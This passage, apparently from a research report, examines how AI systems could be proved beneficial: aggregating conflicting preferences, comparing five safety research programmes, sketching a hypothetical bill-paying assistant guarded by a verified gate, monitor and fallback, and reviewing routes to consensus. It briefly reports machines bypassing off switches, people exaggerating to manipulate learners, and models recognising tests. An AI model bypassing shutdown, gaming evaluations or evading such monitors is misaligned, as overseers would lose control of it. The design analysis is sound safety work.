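Plan C is best on the original scale and plan B is best on the new one, although nobody's ranking of the plans has changed. The second person's attitude to risk hasn't changed either. On both scales, they are indifferent between plan C and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of plan B and a one-third chance of plan A. Their choices therefore can't show which scale is right. All three plans are Pareto-optimal. On the original scale, the machine should choose plan A if the first person has more than 60% of the weight, plan B if the first person has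 less than a third, and plan C in between.

Harsanyi accepted that nobody can add people's utilities until they are in the same units. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he argued that people compare utilities all the time, for instance when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He wrote that these judgements can easily be mistaken but are still meaningful. He thought some economists and philosophers had greatly exaggerated how hard it is to compare people's ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, though he was less confident about comparisons involving, say, very esoteric abstract art. Harsanyi seems right that rough comparisons are possible, and a machine with a lot of data might make better ones. But a proof of total benefit would still have to assume a comparison that people who lost out would have good reason to dispute.

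A convention can set the scales instead. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, assume in one of their models that each person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. Applied to the three plans, this rule chooses plan C whether or not someone has tripled the second person's numbers. But adding an option can change which of the existing plans the rule chooses. Suppose a fourth plan is added, worth 0 to the first person and 10 to the second. The second person's utilities now add up to 25 instead of 15, so each of their points counts for less. Plan A scores 10/16 = 0.625 and plan C scores 6/16 + 6/25 = 0.615. The machine switches to plan A, the worst plan for the second person, because the new option lowered the weight of that person's other preferences.

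Maximising the utility of whoever is worst off would also choose plan C on both scales in the table. Adding 10 to all of the first person's utilities doesn't change anyone's ranking of the plans or which plan has the highest sum. But plan B then gives 10 and 9, so the worst-off rule now chooses plan B. Harsanyi pointed out that maximising the sum requires comparing people's gains and losses, while protecting the worst-off requires comparing how well off people are.

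Critics of Harsanyi, including the economist Amartya Sen, also doubt that utilities derived from gambles measure well-being at all. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi may not have missed any separate quantity. But she accepts that his theorem supports only a weighted sum of individual utilities and does not determine the weights.

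### When people disagree about the facts

If people have different beliefs, fixed weights no longer work. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. If they agree to split the cake, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second deal.

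A machine with fixed weights can't carry out that deal. It would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least two-thirds, and Bob the whole cake only if Alice's weight were at most one-third. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that any policy with fixed weights leaves Alice, Bob or both expecting less than 27.

The weights must instead move towards the person whose predictions come true:

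new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the person gave to what the machine has observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 90% and 10%, so Alice gets the whole cake. The machine also has to use each person's own beliefs when it estimates how good an action will be for them. If everybody has the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the method reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

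Desai and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with two destinations. The first person wanted the machine to reach destination 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The second wanted destination 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. In one run, every move worked. The machine set off for destination 2 but turned towards destination 1 after eight successful moves. The second person had given eight successes in a row a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so their weight relative to the first person's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value. In another run, the first move slipped. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight dropped permanently to zero.

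This could suit companies or states that negotiate over a shared system. Critch mainly wanted to make joint ownership attractive to countries that might otherwise race to build separate systems. But Desai and colleagues point out that even in these cases, a party that has lost its bet may be tempted to stop cooperating.

Giving less weight to people's interests when their beliefs prove wrong would be much harder to defend for the general public. People who had been misled about the safety of a medicine, for example, would find that a public health system gave less weight to their interests as the evidence came in. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, argue that people should have the final say on their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. A regulator that took this view would require developers to measure everyone's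 benefit using one set of evidence-based beliefs. Some people would then expect to lose from a system that the regulator had certified as good for them.

### Why people would exaggerate

A multi-principal assistance game has one machine and several people, each of whom knows only their own preferences. The machine tries to maximise a combination of everyone's payoffs, usually the sum, but each person wants the best outcome for themselves. A person may therefore gain by misleading the machine, whereas in the game with one person and one machine, the person gains by teaching it accurately.

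Suppose two people share an office, and one likes it at 18°C and the other at 22°C. A machine watches each of them set the thermostat and uses the average. If both are honest, it settles on 20°C. If the second person sets 26°C instead, the average is 22°C, which is the temperature they want. The first person can respond by setting 10°C, which brings the average back to 18°C, and the two can go on until they reach the limits of the thermostat.

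Real learning algorithms have the same weakness. In a second paper of that name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a common method that infers preferences by matching the average features of people's behaviour. They showed that a person can quickly compute the most effective exaggeration, so computational difficulty offers no protection. They compared this to Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

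No voting rule can remove the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that if a procedure gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do, it must allow only two outcomes, let a single person choose, or pick at random between procedures of these two kinds. None of these is an acceptable way to run a machine for a large group.

Gibbard's result assumes that people care only about the final outcome. Fickinger and colleagues avoid this result by making people live with the behaviour they demonstrate. In the office, the second person would have to sit at 26°C while the machine watched. Suppose they dislike every degree away from 22°C equally, and the demonstration matters β times as much to them as what the machine does later. Each degree of exaggeration makes the demonstration worse for them by β and moves the final temperature half a degree closer to what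 they want, so they do better by being honest if β is more than 1/2. More generally, Fickinger and colleagues proved that if payoffs are whole numbers no greater than M, then β > M guarantees everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

This condition will often fail, because people train a machine briefly and use it for a long time. If one day of demonstrations sets the office temperature for a year, β is only about 1/365. In one simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, a person had an incentive to be honest only when β was above 100. Smaller values can still help. When three people voted on three options, setting β to 1 reduced the share of possible preferences that gave someone a reason to vote tactically from a third to a ninth.

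Honest demonstrations may also leave out the information the machine needs most. With the three plans in the table, the first person would always demonstrate plan A and the second plan B, so the machine would never learn that both are fairly happy with plan C. Fickinger and colleagues suggest having the machine work with each person in turn and reward them only for choices they haven't made before, so that they work down their list of preferences. The total benefit is then within a factor of roughly √(M log M) of the best possible, where M is now the number of options. For 100 options this factor is about 21, ignoring an unknown constant, so the guarantee is weak.

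### Preferences that change, and preferences to harm

People's preferences change with experience, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. Russell lists such change among the open problems for his approach. He asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

The machine may also cause a person's preferences to change. Suppose someone wants to learn the piano and values an evening of practice at 8 and an evening of short videos at 3. After a few months of videos, they would value practice at 2 and videos at 9. A machine that scores each evening by what the person wants at the time can reach 9 by changing their tastes, but only 8 by helping them practise. If it changes their tastes, it has made them worse off by their original preferences but served them well by their new ones. The inequality V(with) ≥ V(without) therefore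 has no definite meaning until someone specifies which preferences count.

Always using the original preferences would prevent this kind of manipulation, but it would also count much of education as a harm. Russell notes that babies aren't born with adult preferences, and that people seem to pick up many of their preferences from those around them. Another rule would compare the outcome with what the person would have come to want without the machine. To apply it, someone would have to estimate how the person would have developed, and the estimate would become one more assumption in the proof.

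Some people want others to suffer. Suppose that, on the tripled scale, 12 of the 27 points the second person gets from plan B come from pleasure at seeing the first person get nothing. If the machine counts this pleasure, plan B wins with 27. If it doesn't, plan B falls to 15 and plan C wins with 24. Harsanyi later argued for excluding antisocial preferences such as malice and envy.

Agreeing to exclude pure sadism is easy, but many other cases are less clear. Someone who wants a burglar punished may want revenge, justice or safer streets, and their behaviour could look the same in each case. Russell also mentions positional goods, which people value for having more of them than others. If everyone in a street wants the biggest house, no machine can satisfy them all, and it isn't obvious whether that desire involves any malice. The rule for excluding preferences would have to be in place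 before anyone could prove a benefit.

### Alternatives to satisfying preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions, offers methods that need no common scale. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to decide how to combine feedback from people who disagree. Tripling one person's utilities doesn't change the result of a voting rule based on rankings, but such a rule also ignores how strongly people feel. With the three plans, a rule that awards 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second gives every plan 2 points, so C has no advantage as a compromise. A regulator who adopted such methods would have to decide who votes, on which questions and under which voting rule. A company could then try to prove that its system follows the result.

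Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), propose replacing preferences with standards that suit an AI system's social role and that the people affected have negotiated. Human professions already work somewhat like this. A good accountant serves the client but won't falsify the accounts, even if the client wants that. Such standards would deal with many malicious requests without weighing the pleasure of malice. Some, such as a rule that a payments agent must get approval before it transfers money, are also precise enough for engineers to prove that a system follows them. The regulator would still have to decide who takes part in the negotiation, what happens when standards conflict, and what role a general-purpose assistant has, since the same system may act as a tutor, a lawyer and a friend.

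The capability approach, developed by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, judges how well off people are by what they can actually do and be. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply it to AI because they object to putting every part of a person's life on one scale, where a large enough gain in money could make up for any loss. They hold that people have a right to a basic minimum in each important area of life. They also account for differences in what people can do with the same resources. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs but may not be for a frail person. The approach also gives some protection against machines that change people's preferences, because teaching people to want very little would not provide them with the basic minimum.

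A proof based on capabilities might show that nobody falls below the minimum in any area. The regulator would have to choose the areas, set each minimum, decide how to measure it, and add a rule for choosing between systems that all pass. London and Heidari don't currently intend anyone to turn their model into software that checks compliance automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tried.

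The least demanding alternative is to prove only that a system won't cause certain listed harms. Developers would put the list into a safety specification, and nobody would need to add up benefits or decide whose preferences count. Russell's later proposal for red lines works this way. A system could meet the specification and still be useless or cause harms that aren't on the list, so the proof would not show that people are better off. But people who disagree about what a good life is can often agree that nobody should help a terrorist make a biological weapon, so this is the most realistic starting point for regulation.

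The regulator would still have to choose the list of harms and the highest acceptable probability of each, and even these choices involve weighing some people against others. If the law allows a system to injure people with an average probability of one in a million per year, the system could meet this limit while exposing one person in a thousand to a yearly risk of one in a thousand and everyone else to none. To protect that small group, the regulator would have to set the limit for each person instead of for the average.

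## Which principles do the research programmes share, and what would a common template contain?

All the main research programmes state the assumptions behind their guarantees and provide some way to stop a system that goes wrong. Most of them also quantify uncertainty, keep the specification separate from the trained component and produce evidence that outsiders can check. The programmes disagree about whether a machine should learn what people want, whether it should act at all, and whether anyone needs to understand its neural networks. For a narrow product, such as an assistant that pays a household's bills, a common template can work around these disagreements.

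### The principles for verified AI

One programme, verified AI, comes from engineers who prove things about computer chips, software and vehicles. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define its goal as AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. Their main example is a car with an automatic emergency brake. A neural network detects objects in the camera images, and a controller applies the brakes. Seshia and colleagues identify five difficulties in verifying such a system and answer each with a principle:

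1. Model the surroundings from data, with probabilities, and work out what the system assumes about them.
2. Specify the behaviour of the whole system first, then derive what each learned component has to do.
3. Produce simplified versions and explanations of the learned components that a verifier can handle.
4. Develop verification tools that use randomness, give numerical answers and check a large system piece by piece.
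5. Design the system to be verifiable from the start, and back up the proof with checks while it runs.

Starting from the whole system avoids having to define formally what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, which nobody knows how to do and which may be impossible. It is easy to specify instead that the car must keep a minimum distance from every object. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object and must stop at least 5 metres short of it. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car covers 10 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking. The network therefore has to detect the object from at least 40 metres away. It can misclassify a van as a lorry, or miss a signpost 200 metres ahead, without violating the specification.

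This calculation assumes that the road is dry enough for the brakes to work that well. In general, Seshia and colleagues want engineers to find assumptions A about the environment E that guarantee the system S has the required property Φ. A should be as weak as possible, so that it holds in many situations, but the car must also be able to check A while driving. These aims can conflict, because a weak assumption may concern something that no sensor can measure, such as another driver's intentions. Engineers may then have to settle for a stronger assumption that the car can monitor. In a later version of the paper, Seshia and colleagues reported that they had extracted such assumptions automatically only in very simple cases.

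They also doubt that engineers can verify most AI systems without restrictive assumptions, so they want checks at run time. In a technique called Simplex, a complex module that may contain errors does the normal work, and a simple, verified module is ready to take over.

### Five programmes compared

The table compares verified AI with the four programmes described in earlier sections. Tegmark and Omohundro call their proof-carrying programs and secure hardware "provably compliant systems".

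| | Russell's principles | Verified AI | Guaranteed safe AI | Provably compliant systems | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the objective | The machine infers it from people's behaviour | Engineers write it for the whole system and may infer parts of it from data | People write it or a system learns it, ideally after public deliberation about acceptable risk | People write it, and AI helps to find gaps | The predictor has no goal, and people set the limit on risk |
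| Treatment of uncertainty | Probabilities over what people want | Probabilities where data are good, a range of possible behaviours elsewhere | The same, plus an allowance for error in the world model | Mostly none, since proofs about probabilities are an open problem | Probabilities over theories of the world |
| What is proved | People lose nothing on average, and the machine has a reason to allow shutdown | The system meets its specification in the modelled environment | The specification holds in the world model, or the chance of breaking it is below a bound | Code and hardware meet their specifications | Perfect training would give the correct probabilities |
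| What is trusted without proof | The prior and the model of how people act | The environment model and the sensors | The world model and the specification | The specification and the physical model of the hardware | That real training comes close to perfect |
| What happens when an assumption fails | The guarantee lapses, and the machine may stop deferring | A monitor notices, and a verified backup takes over | A monitor disables the AI, and a backup moves the system to a safe state | Hardware erases its keys if it detects tampering, but nothing detects a wrong specification | The guardrail should become less certain and block more, without a guarantee |

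Some of the similarities arise because Seshia, Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro all helped to write the paper on guaranteed safe AI. Their agreement shows that they can describe their work in the same terms, but it is weaker evidence that the terms are right than agreement between five unconnected groups would be.

### What the programmes have in common

The table shows that all five programmes share two principles. Each identifies the assumptions its guarantee depends on, and each has a way to stop the system, though some of these methods are much more reliable than others. In an assistance game, the person is the monitor and the off switch is the fallback, but Carey showed that a machine with a faulty prior may bypass both. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to erase its cryptographic keys when someone tampers with it, but they concede that an attacker could use this feature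 to disable a device. The approach in verified AI and guaranteed safe AI looks best, because the monitor and the fallback are separate from the component that might fail.

Four of the programmes treat uncertainty explicitly. Tegmark and Omohundro mostly discuss properties that either hold or don't, and they list proving bounds on the probability of a bad outcome as a challenge for future research. Engineers who can't estimate probabilities can still cover a range of possible behaviours, as the warehouse robot's model did for walking speeds. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in traffic, a range wide enough to be safe may include so many impossible events that most of the verifier's alarms are false.

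Verified AI, guaranteed safe AI and provably compliant systems keep the specification outside the trained component. The Scientist AI does so only in part, because people choose the acceptable level of risk but a neural network determines what counts as harm. Russell's machine has no written statement of what people want, because it is designed to learn this.

The programmes also differ in how much outsiders can check. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. A Scientist AI would offer explanations that a person or another AI could question point by point, but these are weaker evidence than a proof. Anyone can check the theorem for an assistance game, but checking what a particular machine has inferred about its owner is much harder.

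No programme rejects any of these five principles, so a common template could include them all. Even Russell, whose proposed machine depends least on a written specification, now wants regulators to specify red lines.

### Where they really differ

Russell wants machines to learn what people want, while Tegmark and Omohundro want people to set fixed limits. A fixed limit has the advantage that a system can satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues think every safety specification should have this property, because it relieves the pressure to optimise further. A machine that tries to satisfy preferences as fully as possible can nearly always do a little better, and it may exploit any error in its model of those preferences.

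Fixed limits fail when the people who set them forget something. A machine that accounts for its uncertainty about human preferences has an advantage here. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites research in which such a machine avoids changing things when it doesn't have information about their value to people. But learning preferences is difficult because most kinds of data fit several sets of preferences, however much data there is. For example, someone who always buys the cheapest milk may be short of money or may not care which milk they drink, and observing more of the same purchases won't show which.

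Designers can combine the two approaches. Seshia and colleagues describe controllers that learn only within a safety envelope that engineers compute beforehand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check whether a machine is provably beneficial within an assistance game, which would make Russell's theorem one possible specification. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much to leave to learning, which can differ between products.

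The programmes are harder to reconcile on whether AI should act. Bengio and colleagues argue that most of the dangers of losing control arise only when an AI system has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the system's output to probabilities. Even a forecast can affect the world, for instance if people vote differently after reading an election forecast. The Scientist AI could avoid this by predicting what would happen in an imagined world where it had no influence.

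However, people want AI to act as well as predict. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers. A Scientist AI acting as a guardrail for somebody else's agent must be at least as capable as that agent, so this approach still involves building very capable systems.

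The last disagreement is over whether the main AI can be an opaque neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues allow this if the verifier can establish that the AI's outputs meet the specification. They argue that it may be much easier to describe the world than to explain a skilled system's behaviour, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Tegmark and Omohundro would generally replace networks with ordinary programs. They argue that networks are better at learning but have no advantage once the learning is over, so the replacement should perform just as well. The verified addition program extracted from a small network is very weak evidence that such a replacement would work for a language model.

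Yet Tegmark and Omohundro also say that even an inscrutable AI could recommend actions if it had to supply a safety proof for each one. A template can similarly use an approval gate like the one described earlier, so that only the gate needs a proof.

### A template for an assistant that pays household bills

The shared principles do not yet amount to a template. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2016 that researchers lacked a formal "algebra" for defining and ranking designs, and the comparison above still has to be made in words. The closest thing to a common format is a set of eight examples by Dalrymple and colleagues, which describe the problem, specification, world model and AI system for each use. Some are fairly precise, such as the one for translating code. Others mostly restate what people want, such as that a household robot should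 ensure no harm comes to humans.

The template below is hypothetical, and its figures are invented. It adds a rule for when to ask, the evidence required, a monitor and a fallback.

The assistant pays bills and orders groceries from one bank account. It may not borrow, invest or change its own limits. A language model reads the bills and proposes payments. A separate neural network, the predictor, estimates the chance that each proposal is wrong. A payment is wrong if the household would have refused it knowing the facts, for example because the invoice was fake. A small program, the gate, sends instructions to the bank.

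The guarantees depend on four assumptions:

1. The assistant can reach the account only through the gate.
2. The bank carries out each instruction exactly once.
3. Only the household can approve a payment or add a payee to its list of trusted payees, and it sees the true payee and amount when it does so.
4. The predictor's estimates are never too low.

The specification contains a fixed limit and a probability limit. Under the fixed limit, the gate may pay without approval only if the payee is on the household's list, and these payments may total at most £300 in any 30 days. Under the probability limit, the chance that the assistant makes any wrong payment without approval must be at most 5% per year.

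The gate enforces the probability limit by treating it as a budget. Each unapproved payment uses up its estimated chance of being wrong, and the gate asks for approval if the next payment would take the year's total above 5%:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ 0.05.

The chance that at least one payment is wrong can't exceed the sum of the chances that each one is wrong. This holds even if the mistakes are related, as long as each estimate takes into account everything that has happened so far.

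Suppose the assistant has paid 60 regular bills, each with a 0.01% chance of being wrong, and 20 grocery orders, each with a 0.2% chance. These add 0.6% and 4% to the total counted against its budget, which is now 4.6%. An unusually high water bill arrives, and the predictor estimates a 1% chance that it is wrong. Paying it would raise the total to 5.6%, which is over the budget, so the gate asks the household for approval. As in the off-switch game, asking is useful because people have information the machine lacks. But here the gate enforces the rule, and the language model's reasoning can't override it. Once the budget runs out, the gate will request approval for every payment and people may start approving them unread, so the template should also spread the budget over the year.

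Developers would have to supply different kinds of evidence for the two limits. The fixed limit is a property of a small program, and engineers can prove it with existing tools. If the first three assumptions hold, unapproved payments can't cost the household more than £300 in any 30 days, even if a scammer has complete control of the language model. If nobody noticed, the losses could still reach £3,900 in a year.

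The probability limit also depends on the predictor, which developers can test but not prove accurate. To show with 95% confidence that payments rated at 0.01% are wrong no more than once in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 such payments without an error. A one-month trial with 6,000 households making five of these payments each would provide that many. But it would count only the errors people notice, and a new kind of fraud could make the next month's payments riskier. If all the estimates were ten times too low, the guaranteed limit would be 50% instead of 5%. The £300 limit would still hold, which is why the template uses it for the larger losses.

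The monitor compares the bank statement with the gate's log every day. It also records the wrong payments that people report. If the estimates are sound, a company serving 10,000 households should expect no more than 500 wrong unapproved payments a year. A much higher number would mean that the predictor was unreliable.

If the predictor fails, the gate makes payments only with approval. The assistant can still prepare payments and remind people when they are due. Shutting the assistant down could leave the rent unpaid, so the household also sets up standing orders for essential bills directly with the bank. If the bank statement shows a payment that isn't in the log, somebody may have bypassed the gate, and the bank has to cancel the assistant's access. The assistant's permission expires after a year unless the developer renews the evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such time limits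 because a system is easier to verify for a short period than indefinitely.

The table shows which parts engineers could prove with ordinary software verification:

| Part | What engineers can prove now | What they can only test or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The gate has no command for borrowing, investing or changing its limits | The assistant has no other route to the account |
| Fixed limit | Unapproved payments go only to listed payees and stay within £300 in any 30 days | The bank follows instructions, and the listed accounts belong to the right payees |
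| Probability limit and rule for asking | The estimates for unapproved payments never add up to more than 5% a year | The estimates are not too low |
| Approval | The gate makes no other payment without a valid approval | The person read and understood the request |
| Monitor | It raises an alarm whenever the statement and the log differ | The statement is accurate, and people report wrong payments |
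| Fallback | After an alarm, the gate refuses every unapproved payment | The household pays urgent bills in time |

These proofs limit the harm the assistant can do, but they don't show that it benefits the household. The developer could test for benefits by running a trial that compares late fees, losses and time spent on bills in households with and without the assistant.

### How a template for a self-driving car would differ

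The payments assistant can satisfy its fixed limit by doing nothing, but a moving car doesn't have that option, and its rules can conflict. For example, it may have to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore use a "rulebook", a set of rules with a ranking, in their example of a self-driving car. A rule can be a strict requirement, a quantity to minimise or a bound on a probability, and some rules may have no ranking relative to each other. If "do not hit anyone" ranks above "stay in the lane", which ranks above "give the passengers a smooth ride", the car may cross the line to avoid the cyclist but not to avoid a bump.

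The full rulebook applies only in planned conditions, which might be limited to certain roads, weather and times of day. Monitors check whether these conditions still hold as the car drives. If they don't, a backup system takes over and keeps to a smaller core specification, which relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. For example, in snow heavy enough to hide the lane markings, the core might require only that the car avoid collisions and stop at the roadside. The monitors have to detect the problem in advance, because a backup that starts after the car has begun to skid may be too late. Dalrymple and colleagues allow several levels of backup, each with its own specification.

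The car's fallback is much harder to verify than the assistant's. The gate only has to block payments, while the car's backup still has to sense its surroundings, steer and brake in the conditions that made the main system fail. Any proof about the backup needs a model of how quickly the car can stop on snow and what other drivers might do. Engineers expect to learn parts of that model from data, so those parts can be wrong in the same way as the payments assistant's predictor.

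The rule for asking doesn't work for the car either. A bill can usually wait until someone answers a question, but a passenger can't decide in half a second whether the car should swerve, so the people who write the rulebook have to decide in advance for everyone on the road.

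## How could researchers come to agree, and what stands in the way?

Researchers have agreed on broad goals and on what to study, but none of their main joint statements endorses a design template. The closest thing is a list of ten principles for AI agents from a 2026 conference in Singapore. Cryptographers have shown how a field can settle on a single design, but AI researchers so far cannot agree, as cryptographers could, on what counts as a failure.

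### What researchers have agreed on

In January 2017, more than 100 researchers and other experts met at Asilomar in California to write principles for beneficial AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled a list from earlier reports, surveyed the participants and revised it. Small groups then rewrote the principles, sometimes producing competing versions of the same principle. The final list contained the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

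The "value alignment" principle comes closest to Russell's proposal. Under it, designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to assure that the systems' goals and behaviour match human values, but it doesn't specify what counts as assurance or whose values matter. Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a takeover is likely to kill everyone, both signed the principles. Principles that both could sign were unlikely to settle how to build AI systems. A 2023 California resolution, available on the legislation database LegiScan, recites the principles, but they contain no specific requirements for developers to comply with.

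*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is more technical. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft by a committee of eight that included Russell, Bengio and Tegmark. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the contributors, all in a personal capacity. The paper describes several rounds of comments rather than a vote, so it is hard to tell how strongly people supported any particular item.

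Tegmark and colleagues follow the usual steps of safety engineering, which are specification, validation, design and verification. Under specification, they mention assistance games. Under design, a section called "Guaranteed safety by design" lists three lines of research:

- turning some of what a neural network has learned into verified code
- building world models with formal guarantees
- assembling systems from smaller verified components.

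These are all subjects for study, and the text doesn't choose between them. It also says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most capable (frontier) systems will behave.

A second meeting, in May 2026, produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Under design, a section on building safer agents has replaced the one on safety by design. Safety by design now shares a section on quantitative verification, and Casper and Mindermann say that such methods are not common or practical for frontier systems. They describe the document as a consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document".

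A companion report on AI agents goes further towards design, with ten principles: least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Least privilege, for example, means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The bill-paying assistant in the previous section would follow several of these principles, because its gate limits what it can reach and keeps an auditable log. But the principles are still advice, and developers could follow them with very different designs. Casper and Mindermann add that some are easier to put into practice than others. Shared tools already exist for some, while the principles for groups of agents still need research.

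The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has the widest official backing. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and that more than 100 experts contributed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. The report's earlier *Second Key Update* (2025) states that neither the report nor its panel endorses any particular regulatory approach.

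The 2026 report concludes that society needs layered safeguards and better ways to cope with failures, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes. Layered safeguards are several imperfect protections used at once. A proved component such as the payment gate could be one layer, but the approach doesn't depend on anyone finding a provably safe design.

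Experts have not fully agreed even on red lines, which are easier to state than designs. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes discussions in which participants identified seven areas that need red lines, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The specific red lines they proposed had notable support but not full consensus.

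### Which approaches researchers favour

Surveys suggest that many safety researchers would put their effort elsewhere. In *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas by importance and by how likely further work was to produce progress. Most of the ten highest-rated areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical evaluation and monitoring generally rated higher than theory. With so few respondents and so many areas, the exact order means little, but the overall preference for practical work is fairly clear.

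The research that companies publish also supports this. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers in three areas, including safety by design, and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on safety by design.

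Neither result shows that researchers think proofs would fail. Companies need tests for the models they are about to release, while a design template might take many years. But people who want a template can't assume that the field already agrees with them and that only the drafting remains.

### Three routes to a common design

One way to reach agreement is an open competition. In 1997, the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to replace an old encryption standard whose keys were now short enough to guess. Fifteen designs entered the first round. For two years, the entrants and other cryptographers tried to break the designs and compared their speed on different hardware. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and a winner, the Belgian design Rijndael, in 2000. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

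Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Cryptographers trust it because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. This kind of evidence can take a long time to collect. NIST ran a competition for encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and one candidate, SIKE, got through three rounds. In 2022, nearly five years after its designers submitted it, researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. They found the flaw before SIKE became a standard, but a shorter competition might have missed it.

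Competitions suit ciphers because everyone agrees that a cipher has failed if an attacker can read messages without the key. No similar test exists for whether an AI system is beneficial, but organisers could create one for a narrow product. For the bill-paying assistant, they could publish the specification, a simulated bank and a set of bills, some of them fake. Each team would submit a gate with its proof, and rival teams would win prizes for getting it to make a forbidden payment. To prevent a gate that blocked every payment from winning, the organisers would rank the surviving entries by how many bills they paid and how seldom they interrupted the household.

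The organisers would also have to set the same assumptions for every team. If one team assumed that the household reads every approval request and another did not, nobody could compare their proofs directly. ARIA's eight-week cycles of building and attacking could provide some of the experience needed to run such a contest, although each ARIA team has its own target.

Researchers could also come to agree without a formal decision, through shared benchmarks (standard tests) and reference implementations (working code that anyone can copy). If a design does well on a benchmark and its code is free, other developers may adopt it. However, Casper and Mindermann report that developers repeatedly game and saturate benchmarks, that results often don't carry over to real use, and that some models can recognise when someone is testing them.

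A benchmark for proofs would be harder to game, but teams could still exploit gaps in the specification. The benchmark should therefore include some deliberately faulty specifications and give higher scores to tools that find the faults. Researchers would also need a common format for world models, specifications and certificates, so that one group's checker could read another group's proof.

The third route is a standards committee, whose members revise a text until no important group still objects. The main AI committees are SC 42, which the international bodies ISO and IEC run jointly, and Europe's JTC 21. Both had work under way in May 2026, according to a talk that month by an engineer who takes part in it (Z/Yen, *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*, 2026). SC 42 had a new preliminary item on AI safety, meaning it was exploring the subject before deciding whether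 to write a standard.

Standards committees don't seem to be moving towards a common design. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) summarises a joint statement in which ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union promised to consider social effects and human rights, involve more kinds of people and help countries build expertise. None of these commitments concerns how to build an AI system. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* reports that a panel including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft discussed standards for the management process, which last longer than standards for specific tests. But two companies can follow the same process and build completely different systems.

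A committee would need members who understand formal proofs, and it would need a design that several companies had already tried. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that governments' AI safety institutes are well placed to help because they have technical staff and can bring people together. The three routes would probably work best in sequence, with a competition to find a good design, free code to spread it, and then a committee to write the standard.

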